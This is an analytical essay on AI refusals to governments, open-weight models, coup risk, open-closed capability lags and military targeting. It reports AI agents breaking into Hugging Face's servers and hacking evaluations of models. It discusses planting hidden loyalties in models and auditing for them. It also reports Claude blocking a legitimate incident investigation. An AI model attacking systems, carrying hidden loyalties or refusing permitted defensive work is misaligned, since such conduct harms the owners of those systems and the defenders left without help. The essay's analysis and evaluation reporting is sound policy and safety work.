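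But that target is for research on controlling advanced AI. For automated force, a lead is long enough if it lasts until some other protection is in place, and how long that takes depends on the protection. A legislature might need a year or so to pass a rule that several officers must approve a strike, while a defence against drone swarms could take much longer.

### Time that nobody uses

When people proposed a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense, because the question was always "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of the day were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thinks there is plenty to study, and says that slowing down must not become "an empty exercise".

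The objection is harder to answer for automated force, because the people who would have to use the time may not want to. In a democracy, a ten-month delay could give a legislature enough time to write approval rules into an annual defence bill, if a majority wants them, but four months probably wouldn't. In an autocracy, the checks would restrain the same person who has the power to create them. Outsiders can still use the time to prepare defences or help dissidents protect their communications, for example, but they can't give a foreign police force a duty to refuse unlawful orders. Meanwhile, the regime can use the delay to buy chips and train staff.

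Still, a delay can have some value even if no one uses the extra time. While a government waits for its automated system, it needs human officers, who can refuse orders. Regimes sometimes fall for reasons unrelated to AI, and a delay gives that more time to happen before the regime can do without its soldiers. But a stable regime with willing police loses little by waiting.

### Do restrictions push states to build their own?

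Another objection is that restrictions defeat themselves, because a state that cannot rely on foreign technology will invest in its own, and outsiders will then lose the influence they had. China offers some support for this. NDTV reports that Trump has been open to selling it Nvidia's H200 chips, but that Beijing has avoided them to develop its own sector. NDTV also reports that China has kept narrowing the gap in AI despite the restrictions, as Xi Jinping spends heavily on self-sufficiency.

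Anthropic denies that export controls have sped this up in a way that threatens the American lead. Its paper notes that Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 industrial plan and national chip fund before the controls began. It cites an analysis that puts Huawei's total output of computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who called the effect of American chip supplies "huge, really huge" and dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's self-sufficiency. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for these controls, so its choice of evidence deserves some caution. Anthropic's head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, also treats the advantage as temporary, saying in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that keeping it depends on controlling the technology until China can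 make its own.

Beijing's coolness towards the H200 could mean either that China wanted its own chips all along or that years of controls led it to avoid depending on American ones. The sequence of events can't settle which is right, because we don't know what China would have done without controls. Chinese labs have not become independent in developing models. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* argues that they could not keep up without American help. If restrictions do encourage self-reliance, they have so far done so slowly.

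Even slow progress would shorten the delay. Suppose a refusal delays a government by ten months, six of which are extra fielding time, and the government responds by hiring a permanent team that cuts those six months to one. A second refusal would then delay it by five months. Most states have neither the chip industry nor the AI labs to respond as China has, and are more likely to exchange one foreign dependence for another.

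How the restriction is imposed probably matters too. If a company refuses only to let its model direct weapons, the customer still has good reasons to use it for everything else. An order that abruptly cuts off all foreign users gives every one of them a reason to keep a backup model ready, including those who never wanted it for weapons.

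## The view that open models guard against concentrated power

Both views so far assume that it is worth keeping a strong model from a government, but they differ over whether a company can do it. Some defenders of open models are more afraid that only one government or a handful of companies will have strong models. A company that refuses a government still has the model, and it can change its mind or yield to pressure without telling anyone. If the weights are public, other people can at least respond with the same tools.

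Forethought calls this danger exclusive access, and its examples involve office work as much as weapons. A head of state with sole access to a huge, skilled AI staff could search for loopholes in constitutional limits, aim disinformation at particular voters and choose which opponents to take to court. Governments already have legal powers that they don't fully use because they have too few officials. Cheap AI labour would let a leader use those powers only against his critics.

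Judges with a few clerks could not keep up with such a government. An opposition party with a comparable model might spot the loophole first, and journalists with one could check official claims about as fast as a ministry produced them. For smaller states, the worry is the price and supply of AI. Davidson points out in the AXRP interview that American companies compete to sell AI abroad, which holds prices down. A dictator who controlled those companies could charge extortionate rates unless the rest of the world had another source, such as a published model.

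### What outsiders can inspect and keep

Outsiders can examine an open model without its developer's permission. They can ask it any question, study its internal workings and publish what they find. With a closed model, they see only the answers the developer lets through. Open access could therefore help expose a model that secretly serves its developer's interests.

But Forethought wants auditors to have the training data as well as the weights, and ideally the training code and its change history, because the techniques for planting a hidden loyalty would be much easier to spot there. A developer can publish the weights and keep all of that private. Outsiders can also inspect only the published version, so if a police force downloads a model and retrains it, they learn nothing about what the police changed. Inspection is therefore a far better check on the developer than on a government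 that uses the model.

People who download a model also keep it, whatever happens to the supplier. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that open weights are the only way an AI can truly be its user's property, and could make the difference between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs". Foreign customers have reason to care, since the US government has already cut them off from Anthropic's newest models at short notice. Dissidents do too, because neither a ruler nor the developer can recall a published model, though a ruler can still ban it and punish the people who use it.

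### Jensen Huang and the July 2026 letter

The public argument over open models reached a critical point in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that sharply narrowed the gap with the best closed ones. Within a week, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were improperly distilling other companies' models, and hinted at sanctions or a ban on American companies using Chinese models. This account comes from the Japanese technology news site @IT, summarising an analysis by the research firm RedMonk.

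Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, became the best-known opponent of a ban. In an interview reported in Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), he called the Chinese open models "excellent" and said that American companies should "absolutely" be allowed to use them. TechSpot quotes him as saying that "safety and security is frankly enhanced with open-source", which he argues is because customers, including military ones, can inspect and adapt an open model. According to Noqta, he used his first post on X, on 24 July, to share an open letter supporting open weights, and added that the world also needs frontier closed models.

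Nvidia stands to gain from this position. RedMonk's analysts think the company publishes its own Nemotron models to sell more hardware, and anyone who runs a model on their own machines has to buy chips. But Huang was also contradicting two of his largest customers. Axios counts OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies lobbying Washington against Chinese models, though Anthropic denies that it has ever asked for a ban.

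Twenty-five companies signed the letter at first, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did not. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), although both sell mostly closed models. By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, but Anthropic still had not.

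*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a signed text published by Microsoft, asks policymakers to help startups and researchers get computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The signatories also ask officials not to treat all distillation as theft, and to deal with unlawful copying through narrower legal and commercial measures. They accept that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, but argue that relying on a few closed models is also risky, because it creates single points of failure and leaves critical technology with a few providers.

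By concentration, the signatories mean market power. The letter contains nothing about coups, policing or weapons, and it mentions the US military as a beneficiary of open-source software. It is good evidence that many businesses fear depending on a few AI suppliers, but it is barely relevant to whether open models restrain a government. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, read it as an attempt to prevent American limits on open models. Part of the government already agreed with the signatories. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had written that the leading closed labs were "already a duopoly" in revenue and that they wanted the government to eliminate their open competitors.

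Amodei replied on Anthropic's site that he agreed with much of the letter, including its points about competition and customers' control. He rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily favours defenders. He argued that sufficiently capable models might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while building a defence would take years at best. He wants governments to require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and to use the results to judge whether open ones are more dangerous.

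### Hugging Face's defence with an open model

The signatories also argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) had described such a case eight days earlier. The OpenAI agents that broke into its servers left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face wanted AI agents to read the log, reconstruct the order of events and separate real damage from decoys. This required staff to submit large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code, which Claude's guardrails blocked. Fortune (2026) later reported that the models involved were Opus and Fable.

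Hugging Face's staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines. AI analysis let them do in hours what would usually take days, and none of the credentials mentioned in the log left the company. OpenAI confirmed that Hugging Face had already begun containing the attack with open models when OpenAI's staff contacted it.

Data privacy would matter a great deal to the people this view hopes to protect. A newspaper with leaked police files may not want to send them to a company the government can pressure. A hosted model trained to refuse surveillance work might also refuse to help expose surveillance, much as Claude mistook an investigation for an attack. The attack itself came from closed models, so keeping their weights private did not prevent it.

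Hugging Face wrote that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders to have a suitable model tested and ready before an incident. AI companies could also solve much of the problem by verifying investigators and relaxing the guardrails for them.

### Who gains more from the same download?

A government can connect an open model to drones, police records and data centres and arrest people based on what the model finds, while an opposition party may have little more than its members' computers to connect it to. In response to fears about hackers, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who defends open models, argues that downloading a model's weights does not reproduce its real-world effect without the computers and tools to run it, according to a summary by 4o4 AI. That limit would make open weights less useful to ordinary citizens as well as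 to criminals.

Computing power could keep the two sides unequal even if everything else were the same. Forethought warns that sharing a model may not be enough if a few people hold most of the computers needed to use it fully, since they can run more copies or let each copy work for longer. RedMonk considers Kimi K3, with its 2.8 trillion parameters, too large to run realistically on local machines. The American open models that are easier to run are mostly much smaller.

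The inequality is even greater with weapons. Davidson expects hundreds of specialised systems to control drones, rather than one future general model controlling every drone directly. Somebody has to design, build and connect those systems. A general model can help with that work, but only for someone who has contractors, factories and legal permission to arm machines. If a defence ministry and an opposition party have the same model, only the ministry is likely to produce drones with it.

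Equal access to software helps a leader's opponents more when the contest is over information than when it is over force. Challenging a decree in court, checking official statistics or securing a party's phones takes little besides a good model and competent people. Open weights are therefore a reasonable defence against a leader who hopes to outwit his opponents, but a poor one against a leader who already has automated force. They also let him avoid the monitoring that comes with a hosted model.

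Defenders of openness reply that a state could obtain a strong model anyway, so publishing one mainly helps everyone else. This is hard to dispute for the United States and China. TechSpot reports that the Pentagon has agreements with eight companies for classified work, and Nvidia's open models are only one part of those agreements. If China secretly trained a model for its army and security ministry, as Amodei fears, everyone else would be better off with a published model than with none.

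The reply is weaker for a state with no developer of its own. A public model may be the only strong one that its police can fully control, and the police may have more servers and engineers than all the opposition groups together. Davidson worries that withholding AI from autocracies is "just a delaying tactic", because China will develop its own powerful AI and sell them access. Even so, a Chinese supplier could attach conditions to a hosted service or switch it off, which nobody can do to a downloaded model.

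For such a country, an open-weight release means that no foreign power can cut off the government's AI, but also that no foreign company can refuse to help the government police its own citizens. The citizens gain only if they have more to fear from foreign pressure than from their own rulers.

### What writers on AI-enabled coups recommend

Forethought's researchers, who have written the most about AI-enabled coups, think that making every capability public would reduce exclusive access the most. But they think some capabilities are too dangerous to make public, so they recommend treating each kind of capability differently.

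| Capability | Who should have it, according to Forethought |
|---|---|
| Political and general strategy | The public where possible; otherwise auditors, staff, all political parties and foreign governments |
| Hacking and cyber defence | First the people who secure critical systems, then others |
| AI research | The developer's employees and outside auditors |
| Weapons design and production | No wide sharing; several government bodies oversee it |

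A developer that publishes the weights of a general model releases all of its skills to everyone at once. To follow Forethought's scheme, the developer would have to keep the model on its own servers and decide who may use it for what. The scheme therefore supports wide access more than open weights, and it leaves outsiders relying on the developer to apply the rules fairly.

Forethought also warns that guardrails meant to deny everyone a dangerous capability must be impossible to get around, because a single person who got past them would have the capability alone. A company that refuses a task to all its customers could face this problem if one government can compel it to make an exception.

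Davidson thinks two independent AI companies would provide much of the protection. Each could check the other's models for secret loyalties, and one company's system might run a military robot while the other's could shut it down. He also suggests that companies deposit copies of their weights in a secure store, where inspectors could test them years later with better methods. Neither idea requires publishing weights, but the first fails if the same ruler controls both companies.

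Any case for release also has to count harms unrelated to coups. Once a model can help amateurs make biological weapons, publishing it could lead to many deaths. Someone who thinks that a coup, or a loss of human control over AI, is the greater danger might still accept that risk, because open weights let independent researchers study models in depth and let the public see what AI can do. The trade-off gets worse as models improve, and would probably be a bad one once a model could greatly speed up AI research or copy itself and keep running without human help. There is also much less reason to accept the risk if companies give outside researchers deep access to closed models.

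One possible compromise is to delay the release of open models. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, favors keeping them a year or two behind the frontier so that people have time to prepare for serious risks. Alexander put the actual gap at about six months in August 2026. If open models seem likely to catch up, the post would make developers wait before publishing the weights, and perhaps offer the model as a hosted service in the meantime so that defenders could use it. It argues that the wait should have a fixed length so that red tape and special interests cannot prolong it.

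## How far open models trail closed ones

The hypothetical cases above assumed a value for the capability lag. Published measurements from 2026 range from about two months to about seven, and one press report from late that year suggested the lag could reach nine. The range overstates how much researchers disagree, because they often measured different things.

### How to compute a lag

Researchers usually measure the gap by scoring open and closed models on the same scale. They then count the days from when the first closed model with an equal or higher score went on sale to when the open model's weights became public. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) did this for major releases since May 2024. It used the Progress Index, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis produces by combining many tests into one estimate of general ability.

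Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model on 3 December, so the lag had grown by 29 days, and Raschka put it at 93 days.

The 64-day figure belongs in the delay formula. A government that needed the skill of Fable 5.1 had to wait that long for an open equivalent, and later events won't change that number. The 93-day figure measures the time since a closed model first reached the level of the best open model. It grows by a day every day and falls when someone publishes a stronger open model, so a lag quoted on an open model's launch day is always the most favourable to open models.

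The gap also depends on whose models the government is willing to use. The strongest American open model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 175 days behind when Amazon published it on 1 December. An agency that refuses to run Chinese models is therefore about three months further behind. Raschka's figures for how far earlier models trailed at launch include 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

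Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, avoids the launch-day problem by averaging over time. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months.

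"Not significantly better" is a lenient test. Epoch recalculated the index many times on resampled benchmark results and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148 to 159, while Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released five months earlier, scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 had therefore not caught up under the strict rule, though it could count as level under the lenient one.

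### The 2026 measurements

Two government bodies have measured the lag in hacking with their own tests. The first, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July. It matched each open model with the closed model that performed most like it. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 from June 2026 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In longer attacks on simulated company networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It gives the network attacks less weight because it has only a few of them and can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

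AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. Like AISI, CAISI found in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model's hacking skills were close to those of Opus 4.6. Across software, science, mathematics and hacking combined, however, CAISI found it closest to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two further results, one from a test of spatial understanding that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture and the other from a set of hacking benchmarks. The nine-month estimate comes from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published in late November. It is a projection for Chinese models, based on tighter rules for renting chips and stronger defences against distillation, and the article gives no calculation. The article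 also cites Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months.

The public tracker *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used another scale, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The table shows these results side by side.

| Source | Date in 2026 | What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 29 May | Best open model each day, January to May, on a general index | 4 months on average (6 under the strict rule) |
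| yaroslavvb | 17 June | GLM-5.2 and the first closed model with the same index score | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | 8 July | GLM-5.2 and the closest closed model | 6 months overall, 4 on hacking |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | 23 September | Spatial reasoning from photographs | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | 16 October | GLM-5.3 on hacking benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |
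| Raschka | 4 November | Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day its weights came out | 64 days (93 by 3 December) |
| Tom's Hardware | Late November | Projection for Chinese models, no method given | Up to 9 months |
| Raschka | 1 December | Amazon Ergo on the day its weights came out | 175 days |

Estimates of how far GLM-5.2 trails closed models include 3.4, 4, 6 and nearly 7 months, all published within about five weeks. Since the model was the same, the differences come from the tests and the rules for matching.

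It is hard to say whether the lag is shrinking. AISI saw it narrow on hacking between 2025 and mid-2026, but Epoch's hacking figure for October is at the upper end of AISI's range. Epoch's average lag on general ability was three months for January 2023 to October 2025 and later rose to four. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reaches the most optimistic conclusion for open models, that each generation takes half as long to catch up as the one before.

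Cloutier and colleagues, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and test each era's models on that era's own benchmarks. They measure how long an open model takes to match the *first* closed model of the era. Closed models keep improving in the meantime, so open models can match the first model of each new era sooner than in the last and still be just as far behind the current leader. For a government that needs one particular new ability, such as software that can carry out a long task unaided, the time to match the first closed model is more useful than the gap to the current leader. The analysts admit that their choice of models and benchmarks was partly a matter of taste, and three eras is very little data for a trend.

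### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI jointly ran two main tests on the model and published their results on 23 July, with an update in August (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 recent security flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model tries to build the most powerful attack it can and earns credit for each milestone it reaches. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, the strongest open model in June, scored 24%. CAISI's report two weeks earlier put GLM-5.2 at about 21% on the same benchmark, so differences of a few points mean little. The last milestone is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. The most capable American models reached it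 for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 reached it for none.

In the second test, "The Last Ones", the model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven of ten for the two best closed models.

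AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institutes called the results preliminary because Moonshot's hosting of the model limited the tests they could run, and their overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone. They did not convert the scores into an estimate of how many months Kimi K3 trails closed models.

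These results are also harder to use for judging provider restrictions because the American models ran with their system-level safeguards switched off, whereas the versions on public sale have them on. The tests therefore compare Kimi K3 with what the American companies could provide, which is more than a customer they refuse would get. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

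### One model, 3 points behind or 18

In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 3 points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. In late November, according to Tom's Hardware, it scored 47 against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, a gap of 18 points. In between, Anthropic had released a stronger model and Artificial Analysis had replaced many of the tests that make up the index.

The new tests had a very large effect on scores. In August, Willison noted that the small open model Qwen 3.8 27B had scored 52, but in late November it scored 20. For this reason, Raschka (2026) warns against comparing scores from different versions of the index. His own lag figures use the Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. On that scale, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind on 3 December, even though falling from 3 points behind to 18 looks like a collapse.

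Results on single tests vary as much as results on whole indexes. On one separate leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Kimi K3.1 Pro was rated 1672, between Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting (1676) and Fable 5.1 at its maximum (1669). These differences are within the margin of error, although ten entries ranked above all three. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Kimi K3 third overall, comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and first on a test of automating office software. But six days later, AISI and CAISI reported that it had never achieved code execution on ExploitBench.

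A government looking for a substitute can therefore find one benchmark on which the open model has caught up and another on which it is far behind. Only benchmarks that resemble the government's own task are of much use to it.

### Training aimed at the benchmarks

Developers can train a model to do well on the public tests buyers look at without making it much better at anything else. Epoch's researchers think open developers do this more aggressively than closed ones, because open models tend to score worse on private tests. If they are right, Epoch's estimate of a four-month gap is too low.

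CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 fit this explanation. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, they scored 42% and 78%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

The contrast may also arise because older public tests have become so easy that every strong model scores near the top, which hides real differences. On one set of mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.8. A hard new test separates the models whether or not developers trained them for the old one. In September, Artificial Analysis addressed both problems by dropping a science test on which models were already scoring near the top and adding more private test sets "to prevent gaming"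 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

Results on private tests are the better guide for an army or police force, since its own maps, reports and procedures are not in any public benchmark. But the published scores may understate how well an open model could work for a government. AISI did no special tuning of the open models it tested and thinks it slightly underestimated them. A government with good engineers could train the model further on its own tasks, as the ChatBIT researchers did with Llama.

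### Models that companies keep to themselves

These lags all start from the day a closed model went on sale. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Epoch makes the same point about leading closed labs, which sometimes hold back their best model for safety or commercial reasons. The gap between the best closed model, released or not, and the best open one is therefore probably larger than any figure in the table.

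How much this matters depends on the government. If a company refuses to sell to a customer who could only ever have bought the public version, that customer's lag should be measured from the public release date. A state that can get an unreleased model from a domestic company may have the skill months before the rest of the world, and a foreign government relying on open models would be further behind that state than the table suggests. Open developers can also delay releasing a model's weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service before it published the weights, and until then a foreign government could use the model only on Moonshot's terms.

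### Months behind and skill behind

The lag in months measures how long a government must wait for an open model with a given skill, which is different from how much better the leading model is today. yaroslavvb illustrates the difference with GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index in June, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5, which had gone on sale about a week before, scored 60. When a closed model improves that sharply, the gap in skill widens at once, but the lag in months still grows by only one day each day.

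Epoch reports that the average gap between the leading closed and open models in the first five months of 2026 was 8 ECI points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the length of task that a model could finish half the time, as measured by the research organisation METR. If that relationship still held, the leading closed models in early 2026 could handle tasks about three times as long as the best open ones.

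A gap of that size matters much less when a model only has to meet a fixed standard, such as producing an attack that works on an unpatched browser, than when two armies' planning systems compete. GLM-5.3, which trails closed models by six to seven months, used security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users to write working attacks on six Firefox releases. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, according to Epoch's list.

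The lag can also be measured only for skills that open models have already reached. No open model in the July tests had achieved code execution on ExploitBench, so the lag for that skill was unknown. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large jumps in hacking ability. AISI similarly said that the lag of 4 to 7 months it measured on earlier skills cannot predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

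### What the tests cannot show about military use

None of these tests requires a model to pick out a target, plan a raid or direct a group of drones. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine evaluations in version 5 of its index, covering office work, coding, science and general knowledge, mostly in English text with some images. A model assisting a staff officer would have to work with radar tracks, drone video and intercepted messages in other languages, some of them faked by the enemy. The hacking tests are the closest to a real military task, but AISI states that they don't support conclusions about other capabilities.

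Average scores are also a poor measure of reliability. A hacker can try again after a failure, and if Kimi K3's rate of one success in ten held, 22 independent attempts would give about a 90% chance of breaking into the simulated network at least once. On a real network, early failures might alert the defenders. An army that bombs the wrong building cannot take the strike back, so it needs a model that is right nearly every time, and none of these researchers measured how long open models take to reach that standard.

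Models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they state things that aren't true, and this weakness probably carries over to intelligence work. The new Artificial Analysis index tests for it, and Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese models have fallen slightly further behind on the added benchmarks, including this one. But the hallucination rate makes up only 5% of the index, while an assistant that invents a troop movement would do a commander more harm than good, however well it writes code.

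In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was further behind on long attacks than on short tasks. If the same is true of military work, the lag for planning a campaign may be longer than the lag for summarising a report.

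## What targeting and control tasks need from a model

A system for automated force usually contains several models, each doing a narrower job than a general benchmark tests. One recognises vehicles or people in images from a weapon's own camera or radar. Other software combines reports from many sensors and sources, proposes targets and plans to commanders, or coordinates a group of drones. People still supervise nearly all of this, and a ruler who fears they will refuse orders would gain most from replacing them.

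### What the Chinese military has asked for

The fullest public list of what an army wants from AI comes from China. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposal that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA made the requests public largely to attract companies that had not worked for it before.

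Some PLA requests were for software to spot camouflaged soldiers, track ships by comparing data from several sensors, or translate Ukrainian documents. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft simultaneously from more than 200 miles away. American doctrine divides targeting into six steps: finding a target, identifying and locating it, tracking it, choosing a weapon and a time, striking, and assessing the damage. Most of the PLA's targeting requests covered the first three steps, and a few covered damage assessment. Other requests were for decision-support systems to help commanders plan.

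A request shows only what the PLA wanted to buy, and Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether any of the bids led to a working system. None of the requests was for a major weapon, and most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. The researchers had no classified documents. They used an AI model to pick out and translate the requests, then checked a large subset by hand. The originals are no longer online, so outsiders can't easily repeat the work.

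Reuters reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records for an October 2025 article that The Jerusalem Post carried. It found that a dozen PLA tenders from that year mentioned DeepSeek, and only one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. According to Prokerala's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), two committees of the US House of Representatives found a July 2026 notice that specified DeepSeek for a military hacking range, and an earlier notice for servers that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen in a command system.

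These records mix very different kinds of evidence:

| Kind of evidence | Examples | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Control of 80 aircraft; robot dogs that scout in packs; DeepSeek for a hacking range | What the PLA wanted |
| Patents | Beihang University's use of DeepSeek to improve a drone swarm's decisions against other small drones | That engineers had a design |
| Prototypes and products | The Norinco P60, a combat-support vehicle that drives itself at 50 km/h | That a company showed a machine in public |
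| Claims | Xi'an Technological University's 10,000 scenarios in 48 seconds | What the researchers say they did |
| Confirmed deployments | None that uses an open model for targeting or control | |

Norinco, a state arms maker, unveiled the P60 vehicle in February 2025, and Communist Party officials promoted it as an early showcase for DeepSeek. It isn't clear what DeepSeek does in it. A language model could, for example, interpret a crew's orders while separate software steers. Armed robot dogs have appeared in Chinese drills, but Reuters did not connect them with an open model and could not determine whether anyone had fulfilled the request for dogs that scout in packs.

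The Xi'an researchers said that their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task that would take a team of planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. If the figures are accurate, the system assessed about 208 scenarios a second, and the human team would have about 17 seconds for each. That sounds more like running many quick simulations with slightly different settings than judging one difficult situation as a staff officer would.

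### Recognising objects on board

A weapon that may lose its radio link has to recognise targets with its onboard computer, which favours a small image model trained for one sensor and a limited set of objects. Project Maven, the US military's programme for finding targets in surveillance data, began in 2017, five years before ChatGPT was released. It used convolutional neural networks, an older type of image-recognition software, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a Harvard study group's report.

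Later models can also learn target recognition with fairly modest retraining. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Ramirez, 2026) describes a model for text and images that was retrained to answer detailed questions about military vehicles in radar images. It reached 98% accuracy on a skill that can take a human analyst months of training and years of practice. The work was still in progress and used images from a single public collection, which probably resemble one another far more than real battlefield images would.

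Specialised models are less reliable in unfamiliar surroundings. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model that learned to recognise vehicles in forests and misidentifies them in a desert. Frontier models are trained on a much wider range of images, so they might do better in a new setting.

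The little evidence comparing open and closed models on target recognition is old. *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested models that had received no special training for the task. On one dataset, GPT-4o scored 58 and the best open model, CogVLM, scored 49. With prompts to reason step by step, the best closed model scored 61 and CogVLM scored 56. All these models are now far out of date, and an army would train its model before using it. *VLRS-Bench* (2026) includes newer closed, open and specialised models, but it tests general reasoning about overhead images. No public test appears to compare current open and closed models on military imagery.

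Even if a frontier model recognised objects better, it would be far too large for a drone to carry. Engineers could still use it on the ground to label images or write training software, but they would lose that help if it refused. Open models can do some of this work too. *SAMChat* (2025) used one to caption satellite pictures of missile sites, then trained a small model on the captions.

### Combining sensor data and intelligence

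Part of fusing sensor data is deciding whether a radar return, a satellite image and a radio signal come from the same ship, and then updating the ship's position as new data arrives. Specialised algorithms do this, and the usual obstacles are incompatible equipment, weak signals and slow networks. Ukraine used software from the American company Palantir to combine commercial satellite images with classified intelligence before long-range strikes near Kherson, according to the Belfer Center. An army without satellite images or classified intelligence would gain little from a better language model.

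Language models help more with text, such as intercepted messages, foreign news reports and documents, which they can translate, summarise and check for contradictions. Open models have probably been good enough at translation and summaries for some time. A frontier model might be better at noticing that two sources disagree, but both kinds of model have the hallucination problem described above.

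A government can do a lot of targeting work without a frontier language model. Israel's military used two systems, Lavender and Gospel, to help choose targets in Gaza by processing large amounts of data such as satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) point out in *Mind the Gap* that neither is a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose model behind ChatGPT.

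Khlaaf and West of the AI Now Institute and Whittaker of the messaging service Signal use these systems to criticise AI policy in general. They argue that governments have concentrated on the possibility that AI will help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and have neglected intelligence, surveillance and targeting, where AI already affects who lives and dies. For example, a 2023 US executive order required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Almost no model then in existence passed that threshold, and a small model built to find targets never would. Limits on publishing weights also miss such models, because an army can train its own.

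This is a strong objection to judging a model's danger by its size, though it applies less well to planning, where larger and more general models tend to perform better. President Trump revoked the order in 2025, but other proposals still rely on similar thresholds.

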